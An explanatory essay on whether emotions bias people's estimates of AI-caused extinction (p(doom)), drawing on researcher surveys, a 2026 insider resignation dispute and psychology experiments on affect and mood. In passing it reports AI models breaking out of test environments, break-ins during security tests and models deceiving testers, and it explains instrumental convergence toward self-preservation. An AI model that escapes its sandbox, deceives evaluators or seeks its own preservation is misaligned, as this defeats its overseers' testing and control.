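# Emotional states as a source of bias in AI catastrophe estimates

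## What an AI catastrophe estimate is and how a feeling could distort it

An AI catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, such as humanity losing control of its future. People in the field call this number p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Researchers give theirs in surveys, and company heads quote theirs in interviews. The answers range from almost zero to almost 100%, and people at each end sometimes attribute the other end's estimates to emotion, saying that the pessimists are frightened or in despair, or that the optimists are in denial. Almost nobody has measured AI researchers' moods together with their estimates, so most of the evidence on whether feelings affect such estimates comes from students, patients, financial analysts and the general public.

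p(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly one person believes that AI will cause a catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of house fires by counting past fires, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. People usually explain a subjective probability by comparing it with a lottery. Someone whose p(doom) is 20% considers the catastrophe exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls and 80 white ones. The comparison shows what the person means by 20%, but it gives no reason to choose 20% over 2%. Experience does not correct the number either. A weather forecaster learns within a day whether it rained, whereas human extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecasts.

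The nearest substitute for a track record is a set of forecasts about AI that can be checked against outcomes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than humans at every task would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly right. Other forecasts can only be checked later. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) and 35% among the general public. However, skill at predicting test scores a year ahead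 is weak evidence of skill at predicting human extinction, and a disaster that kills 50 people is very different from extinction.

### The spread of answers

The best-known collection of p(doom) figures comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the group's autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about the chance that AI leads to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 answers to the plainest version had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The median was also 5% when the question was limited to the next 100 years, and 10% when it named human inability to control AI as the cause.

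The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. The standard deviation on the plain version was 23 percentage points, which is larger than the mean. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction. Grace ran another wave in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote in October 2025, still listed its results as "coming soon", so the 2023 figures are the latest published ones. Earlier waves had much the same median, but the share of researchers who thought an extremely bad outcome at least as likely as not rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023).

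Some individual estimates are more extreme than any survey average. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% and the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, that the probability is effectively zero. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave at least 10% for extinction and called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites two higher estimates. Geoffrey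 Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no date attached, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a reported 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown.

Some of this spread is only apparent, because the people quoted are answering different questions. Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, and Williams's applies only if governments and companies do nothing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out a similar problem with the word "doom", which different people use for extinction, for permanent disempowerment or for existential catastrophe in general. Estimates also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that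 the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk, who had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a close variant of the AI Impacts question before the event.

The same kind of self-selection could have produced the AI Impacts result if anxious researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts tested this by looking only at respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman AI. Their median was also 5%, so self-selection probably does not explain the headline figure. Feelings may still have influenced the answers of those who replied.

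Feelings could influence these estimates because few respondents can have calculated them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to take part in Grace and colleagues' survey. He told Scientific American, for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that he doubted most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Grace and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that their respondents are experts in AI but have no special skill in forecasting, and that small changes in wording changed some answers substantially. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people in AI laboratories can use a p(doom) of 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone who has not derived a number from a model could easily base it on a general sense of how bad things look.

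### A probability is not a worry

Asking people how likely a catastrophe is gives a very different picture from asking what worries them. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London survey from the summer of 2024, which gathered 4,260 usable responses from AI researchers. The survey included an open question about the one thing that most worried them about AI. Of the 3,718 who answered it, about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

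This is compatible with the 5% median, though newspaper readers could easily take it as a refutation. A researcher can believe that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about fake news, because it is already here, or because she can picture it, or because she can do something about it. Someone else may put the chance of extinction at 1% and think of little else, since even a 1% chance of everyone dying amounts to a great many expected deaths. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserved, they similarly could not tell whether respondents who marked a scenario as concerning thought it likely or disastrous.

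The 3% also depends on how the London team sorted the replies. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%), and a less strict reader would have counted some of these replies as fear of losing control. Adding all three categories to the 3% for existential risk gives at most about 10%, and probably less, since one reply could fall under several categories. O’Donovan and colleagues object to asking for probabilities at all, arguing that a forecast framed as expert knowledge hides how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are.

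Wanting to slow AI down is different from both worrying about it and thinking a catastrophe likely. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A person could favour that with a p(doom) of 2% or of 80%, so neither a researcher's policy views nor her worries can substitute for her estimate. For the same reason, evidence that a feeling makes people worry more is only indirect evidence that it makes them give higher probabilities.

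### Kinds of feeling

Psychologists use "affect" as the general word for feeling good or bad, which includes both emotions and moods. An emotion is usually brief and is about something, such as the fear an engineer feels when she reads that a model has broken out of its test environment. A mood is milder, lasts longer and is not about any particular thing. A colleague who works on AI safety and has felt flat since November for no reason he can name is in a low mood.

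When people judge risk, the source of a feeling matters more than how long it lasts. An integral emotion is caused by the thing being judged. The engineer's fear of escaped models is integral to her estimate if she still feels it when she writes down her p(doom). An incidental emotion has some other cause. If a researcher's mother died in the spring and he is grieving when he fills in a survey on AI risk that summer, his grief is incidental. His loss is not evidence about AI, so it should not raise his estimate. The engineer's case is harder because her fear is a response to something about AI, and it may be in proportion to the danger or far out of proportion to it.

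In practice, feelings about AI and general moods are hard to separate. Months of thinking about extinction may leave someone in a lasting low mood that no longer seems to be about AI but affects how they judge their health, their marriage and the next AI model.

### Bias, error and the scoring of forecasts

Suppose that grief moves the bereaved researcher's estimate from 10% to 20%. His estimate is then biased, meaning that it differs from the one he would have given on the same evidence without the grief. But if a perfectly informed judge would say 25%, the grief has also made his estimate more accurate. A calm researcher who has misunderstood the evidence may have no emotional bias and still be very wrong. Proof that fear affects p(doom) would therefore not show that p(doom) figures are too high, unless we also knew what they would have been without the fear and what they should be.

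Once outcomes are known, forecasters measure accuracy in two main ways. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A calibrated forecaster who gives 20% to each of ten events will, on average, see two of them occur. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if the event does not happen and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if it does. If two of the ten events occur, the forecaster's average is 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

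Neither measure is much use for judging a single p(doom). Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10%, another puts it at 1%, and humanity survives past that year. The second researcher gets the better Brier score, but this is very weak evidence about who judged the danger better, because the second gave survival a 99% chance and the first gave it 90%, a ratio of only 1.1.

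The sizes of biases are easier to compare in log-odds than in percentages. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A p(doom) of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and log-odds of about −1.39.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 0.0526 | −2.94 |
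| 10% | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 20% | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 99% | 99 | +4.60 |

The advantage of this scale is that influences on a belief can be added together. Evidence or a mood that doubles the odds adds 0.69, wherever a person starts. This raises an estimate of 1% to about 2%, one of 20% to 33%, and one of 99% to 99.5%. The change in percentage points depends on the starting estimate, which is one reason to distrust any claim that fear "adds ten points" to p(doom). An estimate of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so no evidence or feeling of finite size could move it.

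On the log-odds scale, 1% and 99% are 9.2 apart, so a feeling that accounted for the whole gap would have to multiply a person's odds by about 9,800. Doubling the odds would move a person from the survey median of 5% to just under Hubinger's 10%. The format of a question can also shift estimates. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates gave AI extinction probabilities nearly a million times smaller after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. That is a shift of more than 13 in log-odds. AI Impacts cautions that the effect has been found only once, but if format can change answers that much, a study of mood has to hold the format fixed before it can attribute any difference to mood.

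### The September 2026 dispute

The question became public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces a post in which he added that executives and senior researchers phrase things for the press to sound sensible, while "I hear the same people express fear". *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) recounts that Hubinger then publicly agreed with him, giving the figure of over 10%. Days later, Coxon told the BBC that laboratory staff were frightened and that some colleagues were thinking of buying rural property, according to The News International's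 *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026).

This is one former employee's account of what others told him, and nobody has counted how many of his colleagues are afraid. It also doesn't show whether fear influenced their estimates or resulted from them, since people who had calmly arrived at a p(doom) of 30% would have good reason to be frightened.

Sceptics think the insiders are anxious people in a small, anxious world, and that fear inflates their estimates. Coxon gave the break-ins by AI models during security tests that summer as one of his reasons for speaking out. Hall reports that they looked like generally familiar security incidents to Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits. A sceptic will say that only a frightened observer would see them as signs of the end of the world.

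The opposite charge is that denial lowers estimates. Extinction is painful to contemplate, and people whose salary and life's work depend on AI have a further reason to avoid the thought, so they may settle on a low number because it is easier to live with. Those who make this charge can point to Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, who has called talk of AI ending humanity "complete nonsense". Coxon's complaint about executives is different, because he accuses them of saying less than they believe, whereas a person in denial would sincerely report a number that is too low.

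Another possible explanation for both charges is that the two sides hold different beliefs about what AI is. Among the 111 AI experts whom Field surveyed, answers clustered into a view of AI as a controllable tool and a view of it as an uncontrollable agent, and the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the ideas of AI safety research. Only 21% of the sample had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Someone who has never heard that argument could arrive at a low p(doom) without being in denial. But the correlation between familiarity and concern doesn't rule out either charge, since some people may avoid reading about AI risk because it frightens them, while others may become frightened by what they read.

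## The affect heuristic and judgments of AI's risks and benefits

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad they feel about it. A researcher who has never calculated a p(doom) but has to give one in a survey can easily base the number on feelings.

In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) describe how this could work. People come to associate good and bad feelings with the images in their minds. A question about a technology brings up some of these images, and their feelings merge into an overall impression. Answering from that impression is much easier than weighing pros and cons, especially when the question is complicated. Suppose an engineer answering a survey question about AI's risks pictures a swarm of armed drones. The picture feels bad, so AI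 seems dangerous. When she is then asked about AI's benefits, she draws on the same bad feeling, and the benefits seem small. A colleague who thinks first of the scan that caught his father's tumour early would rate the risk low and the benefits high.

If people judge this way, they will see riskier technologies as less beneficial. Yet Finucane and colleagues argue that risk and benefit actually tend to rise together, because societies usually ban things that are both dangerous and useless. There is a more direct reason to expect this with AI, since the same ability often produces both. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a criminal break in, so someone reasoning from what models can do would often raise their estimates of both risk and benefit as the models improve.

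Extinction is a partial exception, because nobody would be left to enjoy the benefits. A calm person who raises her p(doom) should therefore lower the benefits she expects from AI, but only modestly. If she goes from 5% to 20%, the chance that people survive to enjoy the benefits falls from 95% to 80%, or by about a sixth. If the benefits she expects fell much further than that, a change in her feelings about AI would be a plausible explanation.

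### Experiments on risk and benefit

Surveys since the 1970s have found that people tend to rate smoking and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit. The affect heuristic would produce this pattern. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that the more people liked an activity, the lower they tended to judge its risks and the higher its benefits. But that result could also come from calculation, if people who are asked about risk subtract the benefits and report what is left.

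To separate the two explanations, Finucane and colleagues put people under time pressure, which should leave them less opportunity to calculate. They asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars, pesticides and nuclear power plants. Half had as long as they liked, and the other half had 5.2 seconds for each rating. For each item, the researchers checked whether students who saw more risk also saw less benefit. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it, and time pressure made the correlation more negative for 19 of the 23 items. For alcoholic drinks, it fell from 0.07 to −0.71.

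Another analysis of the same data gave weaker results. With two extreme items excluded, the correlation within each student's ratings averaged −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The time pressure was also mild, since the hurried students took about 101 seconds to complete all their risk ratings and the others took about 127.

The second experiment tested cause and effect more directly. In Oregon, 213 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short passage about each technology and rated it again. Each student read only about risks or only about benefits, and the passages described them as either all high or all low. Students who read that nuclear power had a good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They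 also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits.

Across the three technologies and four kinds of passage, the rating that students had read nothing about moved as expected in ten of twelve cases. Individual students' ratings were much less predictable. The passages moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved as expected in 45% of cases, did not change in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

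In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with the same passages and 1,552 people, half American and half British. The table gives the average change in participants' ratings, on the ten-point scale, of the attribute they had not read about.

| What participants read | Expected change in the other rating | Observed change |
|---|---|---|
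| Risk is high | Benefit falls | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit rises | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk falls | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk rises | −0.14 |

The first three effects replicated, but the fourth did not. Participants who read that a technology had little benefit believed it but did not judge the technology riskier. The two cases that had failed in Oregon also involved information about low benefits. Efendić and colleagues suggest that such information may be too dull to change how people feel, or that people may know that useless technologies are rarely very dangerous.

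None of these experiments involved AI. If the pattern carries over, a warning about extinction would make AI's potential medical benefits seem smaller, and an advertisement about cured diseases would make AI seem safer even without mentioning safety. Calling chatbots useless would not make anyone more afraid of them.

The replication confirms that information about one attribute changes judgments of the other but, as Efendić and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that feelings cause the change. Participants could have reasoned their way to the second answer. For example, someone who learns that federal regulators are stationed in every nuclear plant might infer that the government considers the electricity valuable enough to justify the oversight. People may also interpret "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", which would make the two questions nearly the same.

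In *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (2020), Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues tested whether people rate riskier activities as less beneficial because they answer both questions together. They had 575 young Swedes rate 64 activities. The correlation between the activities' average risk and average benefit was −0.85 when the same people rated both and −0.86 when separate groups did, so a wish to give consistent answers cannot explain it. The choice of activities probably explains some of it, since the list ranged from taking cocaine to reading, which really do differ in risk and benefit. In a follow-up with 41 university students, the correlation was weaker among those who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. AI researchers may well be good at such puzzles, which would make them less prone to the affect heuristic than the general public, but 41 students are too few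 to establish this.

### Feeling or memory?

People can also judge a risk by how many cases they remember, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. Memories of deaths are usually unpleasant, so it is hard to tell whether a high estimate comes from the memories or from the feelings they bring. Efendić (2021) tried to separate the two effects in *How do People Judge Risk?*, an experiment with 143 Americans and 11 causes of death, including stomach cancer and car accidents. For each cause, a computer randomly chose whether to ask participants to recall two or eight people they knew of who had died that way, and whether to show them an upsetting photograph. Participants then estimated how many Americans die of that cause each year.

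Participants asked for eight cases gave a median estimate of 30,000 deaths, compared with 25,000 for those asked for two. The eight-case group also wanted to spend more public money on saving a life. The photographs had no detectable effect on either answer. The death estimates matter for p(doom) because they are estimates of a number with a true value, whereas a rating of how "risky" something is can mix its probability with its severity.

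However, the photographs barely changed how people felt. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), the average rating was 17.4 with a photograph and 18.5 without one, probably because stomach cancer is already unpleasant to think about. The experiment therefore shows that a very small change in feeling has little effect, and a strong fear might have more. Efendić also found signs that remembering more cases made people feel worse and that feeling worse raised their estimates, but the statistical evidence was weak.

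If people fall back on their feelings when no cases come to mind, p(doom) would be unusually easy for feelings to influence, because nobody can remember an extinction caused by AI. Efendić mentions earlier indications that people do this, but his own data do not support it. Participants could recall nobody in more than 60% of the judgments, and in those judgments neither the photographs nor the request for more cases made any difference. AI researchers may also recall the nearest thing to a case, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, and treat it as a small version of the catastrophe.

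### Dreadful outcomes

Extinction is about as bad as an outcome can be, and badness alone might make it seem more likely. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) tested this idea in *Estimating the probability of negative events* by showing all participants the same evidence, a grid of 2,236 coloured cells that each stood for an apple tree in a farmer's orchard. One colour marked trees with bad fruit, and participants estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would pick an apple from one of them. Those who read that the bad apples were deadly gave higher estimates than those who read that they tasted unpleasant. Two replications produced the same result, but the effect was small, accounting for 9% of the variation between people in the first experiment, 4% in the second and 2% in the third.

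People made a much larger error that had nothing to do with danger. In the first two experiments, one of the grids had fewer than 5% bad trees, yet people who thought the apples only tasted bad put the chance at 13% on average, which nearly triples the odds. A p(doom) of 13% could likewise be too high because people often overestimate small probabilities.

Later experiments count against fear as the explanation for the effect of deadliness. Harris's (2009) doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, also describes a scenario in which a plane short of fuel has to drop its bomb either into a river or onto the surrounding land. Participants gave the same probability of the bomb missing the river whether the land was a crowded city or empty fields. Harris suspected that the two scenarios gave different results because the farmer could still act,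 by keeping his daughter out of the orchard, whereas the pilot had no choice left.

He and his colleagues therefore reused the deadly apples scenario and varied the farmer's options. Some participants read that he had tried everything and could do no more. Others read that he wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence. The second group gave higher estimates. Fear usually goes with a lack of control, so if fear were inflating the estimates, they should have been higher when the farmer was helpless. In a further experiment, about debris from training flights, severity raised estimates mainly when the air force could still choose another site, though the evidence for that difference was weaker.

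Harris explains the results by how bad each kind of mistake would be. The farmer's daughter may die if he underestimates the danger, whereas overestimating it wastes money on a fence. When one mistake is much worse than the other, it makes sense to lean towards the less serious one. Suppose a researcher is unsure what her p(doom) would be after unlimited reflection, and thinks each percentage point of underestimation is nine times as bad as a point of overestimation. She minimises her expected loss by giving a number she is 90% sure is not too low, which could be far above her best guess. Harris thinks people probably do this without noticing.

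Researchers who believe that governments can still prevent a catastrophe may therefore give higher estimates than they would if they thought nothing could be done, even if they feel no fear. Their estimates would still be too high as forecasts, but calming the researchers would not correct them.

Strong feelings may also make people ignore probabilities. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue that frightened people pay too little attention to how unlikely a disaster is, and so overvalue measures against it. A 2001 experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee is often cited as evidence. According to the summary in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, when an outcome aroused strong feelings, people found the prospect about equally attractive or unattractive whether its probability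 was 1% or 99%.

This finding concerns how people respond to a probability they have been given, so it does not show that dread raises p(doom). It is more relevant to how people act on their estimates. But two researchers with estimates of 1% and 20% who campaign equally hard for a pause in AI development are not necessarily neglecting probability, since a 1% chance of extinction may already be enough to justify a pause.

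People's fear of an event can also be unrelated to how likely they think it is. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) point out in *Risk as Feelings* that many people are terrified of plane crashes, which they know to be very unlikely, but feel little about car accidents, which are more likely. They also cite research showing that people dread hazards that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. Human extinction caused by AI fits that description, so people will probably dread it whatever probability they give it.

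### One feeling behind many answers

A careful p(doom) estimate depends on answers to several smaller questions, such as when very capable AI will arrive and how hard it will be to control. Heninger (2022) suggests in the AI Impacts article *Against a General Factor of Doom* that many people instead start with an overall sense of how bad the future looks and answer each smaller question to match.

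Heninger got the idea from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage from climate change and had little faith in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet. He had expected the opposite, because people who think the present plan is failing ought to be more interested in a backup. He guessed that the experts were expressing general gloom in every answer, including the one about geoengineering.

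His test is to ask many questions that bear on doom but have no obvious connection to each other, and see whether the answers correlate. His nine questions for AI include how soon human-level AI will arrive, how quickly it will improve after that, how hard it is to teach values to an AI, whether small failures will come before catastrophic ones, and how hard it is to design and enforce good rules for AI research. If people who give the gloomy answer to one question tend to give it to all nine, a general factor of doom would be a likely cause.

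Heninger admits that he has no good evidence, only a "vague impression" that many people's answers go together. He looked at three pairs of questions in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. One pair was the chance of extinction through loss of control and the chance of human-level AI within ten years. None of the pairs looked correlated. This is mild evidence against a general factor among these researchers, but Heninger was more interested in people who work on AI safety. He was also unsure how to read the result, since the respondents might have thought carefully about each question or might have had no settled picture of the future.

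Even a strong correlation could have an explanation other than emotional bias. Someone who expects human-level AI in three years has good reason to think that regulators will not be ready and that researchers will not have solved the control problem by then. Someone who sees AI as an uncontrollable agent, as one group in Field's survey did, will give pessimistic answers to several questions because of that one belief. People who learned about AI risk from the same few writers may also have adopted all their opinions together. But Heninger does not think all such answers should correlate. He cites Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who seems to think that if AI arrives sooner, its later progress will probably be less abrupt.

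Heninger himself says the general factor "feels less like an emotional response" than related biases do, since the people he has in mind can give detailed arguments. To tell a feeling from a belief, a survey would need a question that the two lead people to answer differently, such as how many lives AI would save through medicine by 2040 if people kept control of it. Respondents who are gloomy because they expect extremely capable AI should give a high number, while those answering from a bad feeling should give a low one.

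Heninger's remedy is to answer the specific questions independently and then combine the answers into a p(doom). This works only if the feeling doesn't affect the separate answers. If it does, breaking the question up can make the bias worse. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to happen, and a calm researcher gives each a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Her p(doom) is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. A feeling that doubled the odds of catastrophe in her final estimate would raise it to 22%. But if the same feeling doubled the odds at each step, every 50% would become 67%, and her p(doom) would be about 30%.

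A sense of doom might also extend beyond AI. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues asked 1,409 American adults about the end of the world. Nearly a third expected it within their lifetimes. Each participant then judged one randomly chosen type of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological (including unregulated AI). People who thought the end was near judged the risks more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures such as martial law. Differences in neuroticism, a tendency towards negative emotions, did not explain this pattern.

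This is some evidence that one broad expectation influences judgments of many hazards, at least among the American public. But the connection may simply be logical, since anyone who believes the world will end soon must think that something will end it. One result is also hard to explain by a simple feeling that something is good or bad. Participants who thought the end of the world would be a good thing tolerated more risk, as one would expect, but they were also more in favour of extreme action to prevent the world from ending, which Billet's team could not explain.

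Feelings can also affect how people receive new arguments. The economist Tyler Cowen calls one version of this the "fallacy of mood affiliation". As Heninger defines it, people who commit this fallacy respond to how an argument affects the mood around an issue and neglect the argument itself. A pessimist might reject a correct proof that some safety method works because it sounds complacent, and an optimist might dismiss an accurate report of a model deceiving its testers because it sounds hysterical. Even if both reached their original estimates without emotional bias, each would then tend to accept only the evidence that supports their estimate.

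## How an unrelated mood changes risk estimates

A bad mood can make hazards seem more common even when it has nothing to do with them. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky, who gave people short, sad newspaper stories and then asked how often various misfortunes happen. The stories were a form of mood induction, which means deliberately putting people in a good or bad mood. This is more informative than comparing people who are already gloomy or cheerful, because the gloomy ones may know different things or have had worse luck.

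### Sad stories and death estimates

Tversky and Johnson (1981) summarised the first three experiments in *Affect and the Perception of Risk*, and the full paper, with 557 participants in all, followed in 1983. Participants thought they were helping with research on newspaper reporting. They read an invented, graphic report of one person's death that contained almost no information about how common such deaths are. Readers then reported feeling much more depressed than a control group who had not read a report. Later, in a seemingly unrelated questionnaire, participants estimated how many people die from each cause on a list.

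A single death from leukaemia is almost no evidence about the national total, so a perfectly rational reader would not have changed any estimate. Johnson and Tversky thought real readers might raise only their estimate for leukaemia. Readers might instead raise their estimates most for leukaemia, somewhat less for similar diseases such as lung and stomach cancer, and not at all for plane crashes. Or they might raise every estimate.

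Reading a story about a death raised estimates for every cause of death. In the first two experiments of Johnson and Tversky's 1983 paper, readers judged the causes to be about 40% more common than the control group did, and the topic of the story made no difference. A story about a fatal stabbing, for example, raised estimates of homicide no more than estimates of deaths from natural hazards. Johnson and Tversky had not expected this. If the stories worked by making similar deaths easier to remember, as the availability heuristic implies, estimates for similar causes should have risen most.

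The third experiment added nonfatal misfortunes, such as divorce and bankruptcy, and readers raised those estimates too. One story described a series of bad things happening to its main character without mentioning death or risk. It had almost the same effect as the reports of deaths, so the mood probably caused the increase. The 1983 paper also tested a happy story, which lowered all the estimates by a comparable amount.

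For rare events, a 40% increase in estimated frequency adds about 0.34 to the log-odds. If a bad mood raised the log-odds of p(doom) by the same amount, 5% would become about 7%, and 20% would become about 26%. A researcher might well care about a change that large in her own estimate. But it is less than a twenty-fifth of the distance between 1% and 99% on the log-odds scale, so a passing mood could explain very little of the disagreement about AI.

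This comparison could overstate or understate the effect of mood on AI catastrophe estimates. Few people know how many Americans die in tornadoes, and mood probably changes a guess made on the spot more than an estimate someone has defended in print. But a newspaper story causes only a mild, brief low mood, and months of grief might have a larger effect.

Participants can also guess what an experimenter wants and answer accordingly. Johnson and Tversky disguised their purpose, but not every study has. Drace, Desrichard and colleagues (2009), in *Does mood really influence comparative optimism?*, argue that such flaws cast doubt on the earlier evidence that good moods make people more optimistic about their own prospects than about other people's.

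Moods that arise naturally avoid that problem, since no experimenter causes them. Mayer and colleagues (1992) studied them in *Mood-congruent judgment is a general effect*. Mood-congruent judgment is the tendency to think that events matching one's mood are more likely, so that a happy person expects good weather and a sad one expects rain. The effect appeared in three studies of 202, 1,065 and 524 people, the last using a statewide sample outside the laboratory. The judgments didn't concern the participants' own lives, which makes them more like p(doom) than the usual questions about one's own health or career. However, a person's circumstances may affect both her natural mood and her expectations, a problem that mood induction solves.

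When Efendić and colleagues replicated the experiment on nuclear power and other technologies, they found some evidence that the tendency to see risky things as less beneficial depends on incidental mood.

### Matching memories or a misread feeling

Psychologists have two main explanations for these results. The first is that a mood brings matching memories to mind, an idea that Gordon Bower, Alice Isen and others developed in the 1970s and early 1980s. A sad person asked about AI would more easily remember a model that deceived its testers than one that helped a doctor, and she would base her estimate on the examples she remembered. Her reasoning might be sound, but those examples would be a biased sample.

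The second explanation, mood-as-information, is that people often judge something by implicitly asking themselves how they feel about it, and can mistake a mood they already had for a reaction to the question. This involves no change in memory. Suppose a researcher slept badly and feels low when he opens a survey about AI. He reads the question about extinction, notices an unpleasant feeling and takes it as a sign that the danger is serious.

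Both explanations fit Johnson and Tversky's results, since a low mood could either bring back all kinds of bad memories or make every hazard on the list feel worse. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change something else, such as whether people know where their mood came from.

| Situation | If mood brings back matching memories | If people misread their mood |
|---|---|---|
| Someone points out the mood's real cause | The memories remain, so the bias should largely remain | The feeling seems irrelevant, so the bias should shrink |
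| The person thinks longer about the question | She may retrieve more matching memories, so the bias could grow | She finds better evidence than her feeling, so the bias should shrink |

How to correct an estimate depends on which explanation is right. If the second is right, a grieving researcher may only need to remember that he is grieving. If the first is right, he also has to look for the reassuring evidence that his mood kept him from thinking of.

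### The weather study

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested the two explanations in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983), asking participants about life satisfaction rather than risks. *Mood as Information* (2003), their look back at the work, describes a small, dark, soundproofed room in their laboratory that was designed for hearing experiments on monkeys. They told some participants that the room had made earlier students feel depressed or tense, told others that it had made people feel elated, and told a control group nothing about it.

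The 61 undergraduates then described a happy or sad event from their own lives in detail, supposedly to fill the time before a memory test. Those who described a sad event generally reported being less satisfied with life. But the difference disappeared among those who could blame the room for their bad feelings. The memory explanation predicts that these students would still be dissatisfied, because they had just spent many minutes recalling something sad.

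In the second and far more famous experiment, an interviewer pretending to call from out of town telephoned 84 students at the University of Illinois, either on the first sunny days of spring or several days into a spell of rain. She asked how satisfied they were with their lives. They were more satisfied on sunny days than on rainy ones, unless she had first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" The question seems to have reminded students on rainy days why they felt low, so they stopped judging their lives by that mood. In both experiments, pointing to an outside cause changed answers only among people in a bad mood.

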